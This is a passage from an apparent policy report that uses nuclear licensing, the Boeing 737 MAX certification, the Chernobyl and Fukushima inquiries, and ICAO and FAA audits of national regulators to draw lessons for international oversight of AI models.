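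ICAO has an easier way to change its rules. Its council adopts new technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member countries object. Countries that cannot comply must say so. If an AI treaty set out its tests in the main text, they would probably be out of date before enough parliaments had ratified the first amendment. The ICAO procedure is therefore the better model for any rules that depend on the state of the technology.

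### From an empty site to a working reactor

The convention's phrase "a system of licensing" leaves each country much to decide, as the IAEA's guide *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* shows. In the guide, a licence is a legal document that authorises someone to create an installation and carry out specified activities, and it generally covers one stage of the installation's life. The usual stages are site selection, design, construction, commissioning, operation and dismantling. A country can issue a separate licence for each stage, or one licence with points at which work must stop until the regulator agrees that it can continue.

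The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through the American licensing process. Its owners first asked the NRC to approve the site. NRC staff studied earthquakes, flooding, weather, the nearby population and emergency plans, and the commission issued an early site permit in August 2009. The owners chose the AP1000, an already certified design that its manufacturer was revising. The NRC approved the revised design in late 2011.

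In February 2012 the commission voted four to one to grant the combined licence. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it because it did not require the owners to make the safety changes prompted by Fukushima before the plant started operating. The commissioners disagreed even though they were applying the same national rules to the same application.

The licence did not allow the owners to load fuel until the finished plant had met the criteria for several hundred inspections, tests and analyses. A test might show, for example, that a valve closed within the time assumed in the safety analysis. The NRC's inspectors checked a sample of this work, and in August 2022 the agency found that the owners had met all the criteria. The reactor entered commercial service in July 2023, almost fourteen years after the site permit.

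The checks on the finished plant matter because it may not match the certified design. Similarly, an AI developer might submit one version of a model for testing and release another, or change the filters that testers assumed would be in place. Somebody has to confirm that the released system is the one that passed.

Since March 2026, developers of advanced reactors have had another way to get a licence from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) that the NRC had completed a new licensing framework for these reactors more than a year before the legal deadline. The NRC designed the framework for different types of reactor, whereas it developed its older rules around reactors cooled by ordinary water.

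### An approved design and no plant

Britain's counterpart to American design certification is the Generic Design Assessment, but the two differ in legal effect. The NRC issues a certification as a regulation, after inviting public comments, and can then reopen the certified features only on limited grounds. The British assessment is voluntary, and completing it does not give permission to build. At the end, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues a *design acceptance confirmation*, and the environmental regulator issues a matching statement on waste and discharges.

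A company that wants to build the design in Britain still needs a nuclear site licence from the ONR. The ONR then checks whether the company has enough qualified staff, controls the land, and understands the design well enough to be responsible for it. The company also needs planning consent from the government and environmental permits. After granting the licence, the ONR can hold up important steps, such as pouring the first safety-related concrete, until it is satisfied.

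The ONR accepted a Japanese design, the UK ABWR, in December 2017. Hitachi planned to build it at Wylfa in Wales but suspended the project in January 2019 and later withdrew without building it. The United States has certified several designs, but companies there have completed only the AP1000. Approving a design early reduces the risk of finding technical problems late, but it has no effect on financing, local opposition or the price of electricity.

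Countries could use this separation to share the review of a design, but most still make both decisions themselves. Nuclear licensing is therefore weak evidence that governments would let an international regulator decide part of an AI approval.

### Stronger rules in Europe

European Union countries have accepted more obligations through two Euratom directives, adopted in 2009 and 2014, which make many nuclear safety principles binding in EU law. National regulators must make decisions independently, and countries must assess their own regulatory systems at least every ten years and invite foreign experts to review them. Malta wrote the ten-year assessment and the invitation to foreign experts into its own law, although it has no nuclear power stations.

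The 2014 directive also contains an objective similar to the one Switzerland tried and failed to add to the convention. New reactors must be designed to prevent accidents and, if one occurs, to avoid radioactive releases that are large or come too early for people to be protected. For older reactors, the objective is a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. If a government fails to carry out a directive, the European Commission can take the government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually fine it.

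No EU body licenses reactors. In a 2002 case about Euratom's membership of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the Court of Justice found that the Euratom treaty does not empower Euratom to authorise the construction or operation of a plant, but does allow it to legislate for a system of authorisation that member states must apply. An international AI body with equivalent powers could require every member to examine frontier models before release and take a negligent government to court, but could not approve or refuse a model itself.

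### Counting fuel is not testing safety

The IAEA has inspectors with real powers, which is one reason people who want an international AI regulator often mention it. These inspectors work on *safeguards*, the system for verifying that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article III.A.5 of the agency's Statute gives it this power, and most countries have accepted it through the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreements with the agency. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find, count fuel assemblies, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. If a country does not comply, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

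An IAEA inspector could account for every fuel rod in a reactor whose emergency pumps did not work, because checking the pumps is the national regulator's job. The agency has strong powers to verify how nuclear material is used but mostly advisory ones over reactor safety. Governments accept its inspections because each wants to know that its rivals are not building weapons, but they have had much less interest in letting a rival's engineers judge the safety of their reactors. A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" may therefore mean either inspectors who verify where advanced chips are and what companies use them for, or a body that writes standards for safe models.

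### What happened when a president ordered a change

The United States has recently tested how much the voluntary standards constrain a powerful country. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the cost. It directs the agency to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Section 5(b) also directs it to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection.

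One is ALARA, and the other is the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. The usual estimate is that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. Under the model, 50 millisieverts adds about 0.25 points and 1 millisievert about 0.005. Researchers can observe the effect at high doses, but at very low doses they can't distinguish it from the cancers people develop anyway. The order calls the model flawed and tells the NRC to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed.

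The NRC answered with a proposed rule in July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It also rejected a system based only on determinate limits. One analysis it relied on concluded that if a safe threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 millisieverts, far below the annual limit of 50 for American workers.

The NRC did what the White House wanted on ALARA, proposing to replace the term in its regulations with a "graded approach", in which a plant must take specified measures as doses pass specified levels. The NRC says nobody knows when a dose is low enough to satisfy the old rule. It found that companies differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that they generally spend well above the value in the NRC's guidance. Ho Nieh, the chairman, said designers of new reactors are trying to hit "a moving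 target" when they decide how much shielding to install, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*.

That is a fair criticism of a vague rule, but the NRC estimated that the whole proposal would save industry only about $9.5 million a year. As recently as 2021, the NRC refused petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that the rule required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now says that this description is still correct but that companies and inspectors have not applied the rule that way.

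Nieh told reporters that the radiation limits for workers and the public were not changing, according to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). The proposal does keep the main limits, but it would let some workers exceed the annual limit if their total dose over several years stayed within a cap, and would let companies apply for higher public limits case by case. It would also raise the limits on doses from a plant's discharges, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

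Opinion outside the agency is divided. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former officials of the US environmental regulator, wrote in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that the changes should be "entirely redone or abandoned". McGuire reports that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, welcomed the decision to keep the linear model but had concerns about other parts. McDermott reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

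The international standards evidently mattered enough to the NRC for it to argue that it was complying with them. It maintains that its graded approach meets the IAEA's description of optimisation in GSR Part 3 and therefore also satisfies Article 15 of the convention. This is debatable, because Article 15 requires doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable as well as within limits, whereas the NRC defines its graded approach as a way of making sure that nobody exceeds the limits. A plant could follow the new rule and still not make an inexpensive dose reduction. The NRC answers that its required measures already define what is reasonable. No court or international body can settle the dispute, so the American reading stands unless other members can persuade the United States to change it.

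The NRC kept the linear model for scientific reasons, and might have done so even if the IAEA had never published a standard. The order directed it only to "reconsider" the model, which it did. The case shows that a determined government can reinterpret even a treaty obligation, but that the scientific record makes some changes hard for its regulator to defend.

An older disagreement, over radiation limits for workers, shows more clearly that national regulators can depart from IAEA standards. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent expert body, recommended the lower limit that now appears in GSR Part 3, the IAEA's radiation safety standard. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to adopt it in 1991, and in 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to develop a lower limit. An American worker may therefore receive up to 250 millisieverts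 over five years, compared with 100 under the IAEA's standard. The United States has kept its higher limit for 35 years and remained one of the agency's most influential members.

The order also told the NRC to approve designs already tested by the Energy or Defense Department after reviewing only the risks that those departments had not addressed. The final rule of October 2026 is more cautious. It lets applicants use the departments' data and analyses, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026). The NRC has thus accepted another body's evidence without accepting its conclusion, even though both belong to the same government.

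In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor experts to novel or safety-significant issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The IAEA could not have prevented either change. Routine administrative work has slowed the programme more than foreign standards have. The order's deadline for final rules was 23 November 2026, but a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed the radiation rule for 17 February 2027.

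### Why governments keep the licence

Governments have good reason to insist on deciding whether a reactor may run, because they must deal with the consequences of an accident. The country around the reactor must evacuate people, treat the injured and clean the land, and its government may have to pay much of the bill. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* adds international money to compensation under national law, but only after that country has ensured that a first large sum is available.

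The site also affects safety. The same design may need different foundations in an earthquake zone and different cooling beside a warm river. A foreign regulator would have to learn this from local experts, and would not know whether the local police could evacuate a nearby town in time.

Technical findings about a plant also can't settle whether the public consents to nuclear power. In 1978, after finishing a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, Austria held a referendum on whether to use nuclear power at all. Just over half the voters said no, and the plant never opened.

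Austria also illustrates the objection to national licensing. The Czech plant at Temelín stands about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border, and Austrian voters had no say in whether it opened. Article 17 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires a country planning a reactor to consult neighbours the reactor is likely to affect and, on request, to give them enough information to make their own assessment. Neighbours can object, but they have no veto. The IAEA acknowledges that radiation risks may cross borders, and Chernobyl had already spread radioactive material across much of Europe by the time the convention gave neighbours these rights.

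These reasons apply unevenly to AI. The site is a weak reason for national licensing, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not depend on local conditions such as geology. Consent is as strong a reason for AI as for reactors, since one country may refuse a use of AI that another welcomes. Emergency response is also national, at least for hospitals and power grids that an attack might disable. But a model can harm countries far from the one that examines it, so a neighbour's right to be consulted, roughly what Austria has over Temelín, would protect few of the countries at risk.

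## What accident inquiries found about relying on another regulator

In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that dates from 1967. EASA validated it later that month, relying on the FAA for most of the examination. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights the same software pushed the nose down.

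The most detailed account of the approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records, and it severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. Foreign authorities had more input into the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA convened the review team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of the EU, China, Brazil and Indonesia. American export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations limited what the team could see.

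### How MCAS worked and grew

Boeing wanted to fit the 737 with larger, more efficient engines, but the aircraft sits too low for them to hang in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. In one steep test turn, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although American rules require the force to change smoothly.

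Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor on the front of the aircraft reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally. It could also activate again after the pilots had countered it, and on the Lion Air flight it activated more than 20 times.

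The original version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in manoeuvres that airline passengers hardly ever experience. In March 2016, after test pilots disliked how the aircraft handled near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not update the safety analysis, because it considered high speed the critical case. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented analysis of risks or failures for any later version of the software, including the one the FAA certified.

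Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise and counter a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would by then have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. Without intervention, MCAS would move it the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies behind the FAA's own guidance on reaction times, and pointed to a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer. Every authority that relied on the FAA's findings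 also relied on the four-second assumption, probably without knowing it.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The Boeing unit that made findings on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. The FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans, or 87%. It had meant to approve both safety analyses covering MCAS, but it delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

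The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, but did not object to delegation itself. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Under company procedure, these employees had to try to resolve any difficulty within their unit before involving the FAA's engineers.

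A government institute that supervises AI developers' own tests could easily end up as outnumbered as the FAA's office was. A foreign regulator deciding whether to rely on that institute should ask which results the institute's staff checked themselves and whether those staff can talk freely to the developer's testers.

### What foreign authorities knew

In 2013 Boeing employees met to decide how to describe MCAS. According to their minutes, if Boeing emphasised that the function was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser, and to use the same description in their technical presentation to EASA. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA approved the plan.

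Boeing told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. Boeing also said it had told regulators that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The committee's staff accepted that Boeing had not hidden MCAS from regulators, but concluded that the company had downplayed it.

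An authority could have known that MCAS existed without knowing that a single faulty sensor could activate it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even the FAA's technical staff could not have learned the system's structure, inputs or limits from the documents Boeing submitted. If so, the FAA could not have explained them to EASA. But the review did not examine what Boeing or the FAA told validating authorities before they approved the aircraft, so the evidence of what those authorities were told comes mainly from Boeing's minutes and its denial.

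How Boeing described MCAS mattered because a validating authority looks more closely at novel features. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS novel, partly because a military tanker already had a system with that name. The tanker's version used at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that, given these differences, the 737 MAX version should have counted as novel. AI regulators would face similar arguments when a developer described a new model as an update of an old one.

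EASA recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of how single and multiple failures would affect the whole aircraft, but Boeing kept it internal. The analysis might not have exposed the danger, because it covered only what Boeing considered the worst combination of sensor failures and Boeing did not revise it after adding MCAS. However, a reviewer could at least have noticed that it left out the failure of a single sensor.

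Brazil's authority included MCAS in its own list, made for pilot training, of differences between the 737 MAX and its predecessor. Most pilots elsewhere heard nothing about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove it from the crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and investigators could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew.

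Some of the assumptions behind the American approval also fitted foreign airlines badly. Boeing argued for keeping some older features because 737 MAX pilots would already have experience of the previous model. But Air Canada had not bought any earlier 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the 737 MAX. The FAA also required pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience before joining an airline, while some other countries did not. An examination can be sound for the country that carries it out but misleading elsewhere, just as English-language tests of an AI model's safeguards may show little about how well those safeguards work in Amharic.

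Published documents could mislead a foreign authority too. The aircraft's official data sheet implied that a rule on designing cockpit equipment around pilots' abilities applied to the whole aircraft, but Boeing and the FAA had applied it only in part, and nobody assessed MCAS against it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also had doubts about compliance with several other rules, and it warned more broadly that meeting every rule does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed the approval of MCAS and drafted a report that found no breach by Boeing. A statement of compliance alone would have given an importing authority no reason for concern.

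### Between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add flight manual instructions for handling a stabiliser that moved by itself. The order did not mention MCAS. The FAA later estimated that the fleet could have another 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told congressional investigators that he was not familiar with the details of that analysis.

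The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that after a fatal crash, other authorities depend on the State of Design to protect their interests. That country often receives information from the accident investigation that it may not pass on, and it applies its own view of tolerable risk. The team's members suggested that after such a crash the FAA should consider cutting the risk it tolerates to between 10% and 25% of the usual level, and that it should share as much safety information as the rules permit. Their own work had suffered because officials withheld information while the accidents were under investigation.

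After the Ethiopian crash, other authorities acted without waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, and Indonesia followed within hours. The FAA told its counterparts on 11 March that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. Singapore, Australia and Britain acted on 12 March, and EASA grounded the type across Europe that evening. Canada followed on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested similarities between the two flights, and the United States grounded the aircraft later that day. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the FAA as the last authority to act.

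The first countries to ground the aircraft knew less about it than the FAA did. They acted because two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed shortly after take-off within five months. They needed the legal power to stop relying on the FAA, but they did not need to find the fault themselves. A country that relies on foreign AI tests would want the same power, and should be able to use it without first proving the tests wrong.

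### What changed in aviation

Congress had long encouraged the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Congress changed course in December 2020 by passing a reform law as part of a large spending act, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Comprehensive Aircraft Certification Reform Legislation Advances to President’s Desk*.

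*Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), a summary by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists the act's main provisions. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical or novel feature until the agency has validated the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature. It must approve each new company employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who harass or threaten those employees face fines. FAA staff may not receive higher pay simply for meeting a certification deadline. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot, or pay up to $1 million.

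That duty of disclosure is owed to the FAA, airlines and pilots. Foreign authorities benefit only indirectly, through better manuals and a better-informed FAA. The law also expands the FAA's programmes for helping foreign authorities and requires it to lead work on international standards for changed designs. These measures make the FAA more trustworthy but do little to help another authority check whether it can rely on the FAA.

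EASA had already begun to do its own checks. In 2019 it told the FAA that it would not delegate approval of Boeing's changes back to the FAA, and that it would review the flight controls more broadly than the changes to MCAS required. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The new software compares readings from both sensors and acts only once per event, and pilots can overpower it.

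The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later on nearly the same terms. Unlike the FAA, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning that kept shaking the control column, and it temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. The separate European examination thus changed little in the aircraft, and its main value was that European passengers no longer had to rely on the judgment of an agency that had been wrong.

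EASA also announced that it would examine the safety-critical parts of future American designs more closely. In 2021 the United States objected that this could breach the bilateral agreement. Each side had a case, since the agreement protects both Europe's right to choose its own level of safety and the FAA's right to have its findings accepted. EASA could examine more if it could point to something novel or a known safety problem, but a general distrust of American findings would have been hard to justify under the rules.

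Later events suggest that EASA adjusted how much it relied on the FAA according to risk. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA grounded the affected aircraft the next day, and EASA immediately adopted the FAA's order. That October the two agencies agreed on the lighter process for low-risk aircraft. They did so partly to save staff, so the agreement doesn't prove that EASA's confidence in the FAA had fully returned.

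Sorting by risk would have kept an airliner such as the 737 MAX out of the lightest process, but it might not have led anyone to examine MCAS, because Boeing presented the function as a small addition to a familiar system. In a risk-based arrangement for AI, the second regulator needs to choose some of the checks itself, including checks on features that the developer and the first regulator consider routine.

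### Chernobyl

Nuclear regulators do not usually license a reactor just because a foreign regulator has approved it, so nuclear accidents can't show an error passing from one country's licence to another's. But governments and experts abroad still depend on what the reactor's home country tells them.

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That August, Soviet delegates explained the accident at an IAEA meeting in Vienna, and the agency's expert advisory group based its first report on their account. The report mainly blamed the plant's operators.

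The group revised this judgement in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), after Soviet investigators released more about the design. The control rods, meant to shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power as they entered the core. Engineers had measured the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, but the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. The group also found that the Soviet regulator had been ineffective and not truly independent. So for six years, the leading international account of the accident repeated a misleading explanation from the country responsible for the reactor.

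Governments first addressed the lack of warning. In September 1986 they adopted two treaties at the IAEA, one requiring a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders and the other arranging emergency help. In 1989 nuclear plant operators founded an association to review one another's practices. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994.

None of these arrangements let outsiders close a dangerous reactor. Ukraine kept the last Chernobyl unit running until December 2000 and closed it after Western governments had promised financial help. Lithuania shut Ignalina's two reactors in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union had made this a condition of membership. Outsiders succeeded when they could offer something the government wanted. If an international AI body had only advisory powers, its members could give its advice similar force by making access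 to their markets depend on its findings.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. The flood knocked out most of the emergency power, and the fuel in three reactors melted. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it asked for further study and did not build new defences.

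The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission on the Fukushima accident, which reported in July 2012. The commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity at the plant, and that the regulators had not made TEPCO act.

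After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare ways of cooling their reactors if an explosion or fire destroyed much of the site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission believed the measures might have prevented the accident.

The IAEA made similar criticisms in more diplomatic language in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). It described a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident on this scale was unthinkable, which neither the regulators nor the government had challenged. Several organisations shared responsibility for safety, and it was not fully clear which could issue binding instructions without delay. Japanese practice also fell short of international practice on reassessing natural hazards and preparing for severe accidents. The IAEA concluded that a regulator needs independence, legal authority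 and technical competence.

In June 2007, four years before the accident, an IAEA team of foreign regulators reviewed NISA at Japan's invitation. The team advised the government to clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, and suggested that the law should express NISA's independence more clearly. These were two of the weaknesses that the inquiries later identified.

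The 2007 team's advice was milder than it may sound now. The team considered NISA effectively independent in practice, praised much of the Japanese system, and did not warn about a tsunami at Fukushima. A government could reasonably conclude from the report that it needed only minor legal changes, and that these were not urgent. The IAEA could not compel Japan to make even those changes. No follow-up mission had taken place by the time of the accident, and Japan created a separate regulator only in September 2012.

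The reviewers underestimated how close NISA was to the industry, and nobody could enforce the part they got right. Binding powers would have solved only the second problem. To solve the first, reviewers would have needed to examine how NISA behaved when a safety measure was expensive for a company, as well as its legal position.

The 737 MAX shows the opposite danger. Foreign authorities relied on the FAA's findings, so an American mistake reached airlines around the world. If countries relied on one AI examiner's findings in the same way, they would need a way to discover its mistakes. They would also need a reason to act on its correct findings if those findings were purely advisory. Both weaknesses can exist in one arrangement. EASA relied on the FAA, yet Boeing did not submit its failure analysis after EASA made a recommendation about it.

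### The accidents that did not happen

These inquiries cover very few cases. The two 737 MAX crashes involved the same design and the same approval, so they are closer to one regulatory failure than two. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that airliners had recently had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. Many of the airliners making those flights had been approved through the same system of delegation and validation.

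Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it probably wasn't, but that a pilot trying to counteract it could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The reply now reads like a description of both crashes, but investigators knew what to look for in hundreds of thousands of pages. A regulator in 2016 would have had to recognise its importance among many other technical questions.

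Accident inquiries understate the value of a second regulator's review, because when a review prevents an accident there is nothing to investigate. In the late 1950s, Britain's Air Registration Board refused to approve the Boeing 707, which already had American approval, because the board's test pilot found the aircraft too hard to control with an engine out. Boeing enlarged the tail fin and improved the rudder controls, which also benefited airlines elsewhere. Nobody knows how many crashes these changes prevented.

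## What audits and peer reviews of regulators show

Before one country relies on another's regulator, it needs to know whether that regulator has the legal powers, staff and independence to do its job. Four programmes examine this. ICAO audits national aviation authorities, and the United States assesses the authorities of countries whose airlines fly there. The IAEA organises *peer reviews*, in which officials from other countries examine a nuclear regulator and make recommendations. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety also review one another's reports. All four examine the regulator as an institution, unlike the sampling audits between the FAA and EASA, which check individual approvals.

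| | ICAO audit | US assessment | IAEA peer review | Nuclear convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is examined | All 193 members | Countries whose airlines serve the US or want to | Countries that ask; EU members must ask | All 98 members |
| By whom | ICAO staff and experts lent by governments | The FAA | Regulators from other countries, with IAEA staff | The other members, in groups |
| How often | No fixed interval | When the FAA sees a need | Every ten years, as a recommendation | Normally every three years |
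| What is published | Scores for each country | One of two categories | The report, unless the country objects | National reports, unless the country objects |
| After a bad result | A public warning in serious cases | No new services to the US | A follow-up visit | More questions at the next meeting |

### ICAO's 790 questions

ICAO started its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999. Auditors work through a list of *protocol questions* based on the Chicago Convention and ICAO's standards and guidance. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The questions cover, for example, whether inspectors have a legal right to enter an airline's premises and whether the authority trains them.

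A country's *effective implementation* score is the percentage of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. Every question has the same weight, so a country loses as much for an incomplete procedure as for failing to inspect its airlines. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

The audited country has to prove that it complies. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence, they record a failure, so a government gains nothing by withholding documents, but it can still delay the audit. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) reports that governments obtained ten postponements in the three years to 2024 and another seven in 2025, when ICAO completed only 20 audits and other activities. Under the latest manual, ICAO can respond to a postponement by demanding information and, if appropriate, issuing a *significant safety concern*.

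A significant safety concern is ICAO's most serious finding. It normally means that a country is letting an airline or another company use an approval without meeting the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO publishes these concerns with each country's scores. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* cautions that a concern does not necessarily mean the country's airlines have a particular deficiency, because the finding is about the government's supervision.

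The worldwide average score reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO, up from 62.5% in 2014. ICAO gives no overall score for each region, but it does publish regional averages for parts of the audit. These are the figures for the end of 2024, in per cent:

| Region | Aviation law | Continuing surveillance | Resolving safety problems | Airworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 69 | 63 | 57 | 80 |
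| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74 | 46 | 38 | 80 |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85 | 77 | 70 | 87 |
| Middle East | 84 | 68 | 61 | 89 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 75 | 58 | 57 | 78 |
| South America | 78 | 62 | 64 | 81 |
| West and Central Africa | 83 | 48 | 36 | 78 |
| World | 78 | 63 | 57 | 83 |

West and Central Africa score almost as well as Europe on aviation law but only about half as well on resolving safety problems. A parliament can adopt a model law in one session, but making an airline correct a fault takes inspectors, money and political support. ICAO found that 45% of countries do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because the industry pays more. Governments that want to test frontier models also struggle to compete with developers for staff. An audit of AI regulators that weighted legislation heavily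 would make many of them look more prepared than they are.

Scores can also go out of date. In the decade to 2024, ICAO compared 89 audits with the same country's previous audit. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the larger number of improvements as a sign that its programme works. But the changes also show that a country's last score can be a poor guide to its present condition. ICAO carried out 36 audits in the three years to 2024, as well as narrower checks. At that rate, it would need 16 years to audit every member once. Its officials are considering whether audit results should expire after a certain number of years.

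The narrower checks include *validation missions*, in which a team verifies that a country has corrected earlier failures. After one in April 2026, Nigeria's score rose to 91.45%, from 70.12% in 2023, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. The rise is good evidence that Nigeria corrected many of the failures, but weaker evidence about the questions it had already passed, since the mission was meant to check the corrections.

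### Losing access to the American market

The FAA has run its own International Aviation Safety Assessment programme since 1992. FAA staff check whether a foreign authority meets ICAO's standards for licensing crews and supervising the operation and maintenance of airliners. The FAA then puts the country in Category 1 if the authority meets the standards, or Category 2 if it does not.

Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, so its airlines could not expand on their most important foreign routes during the recovery from the pandemic, while American competitors could.

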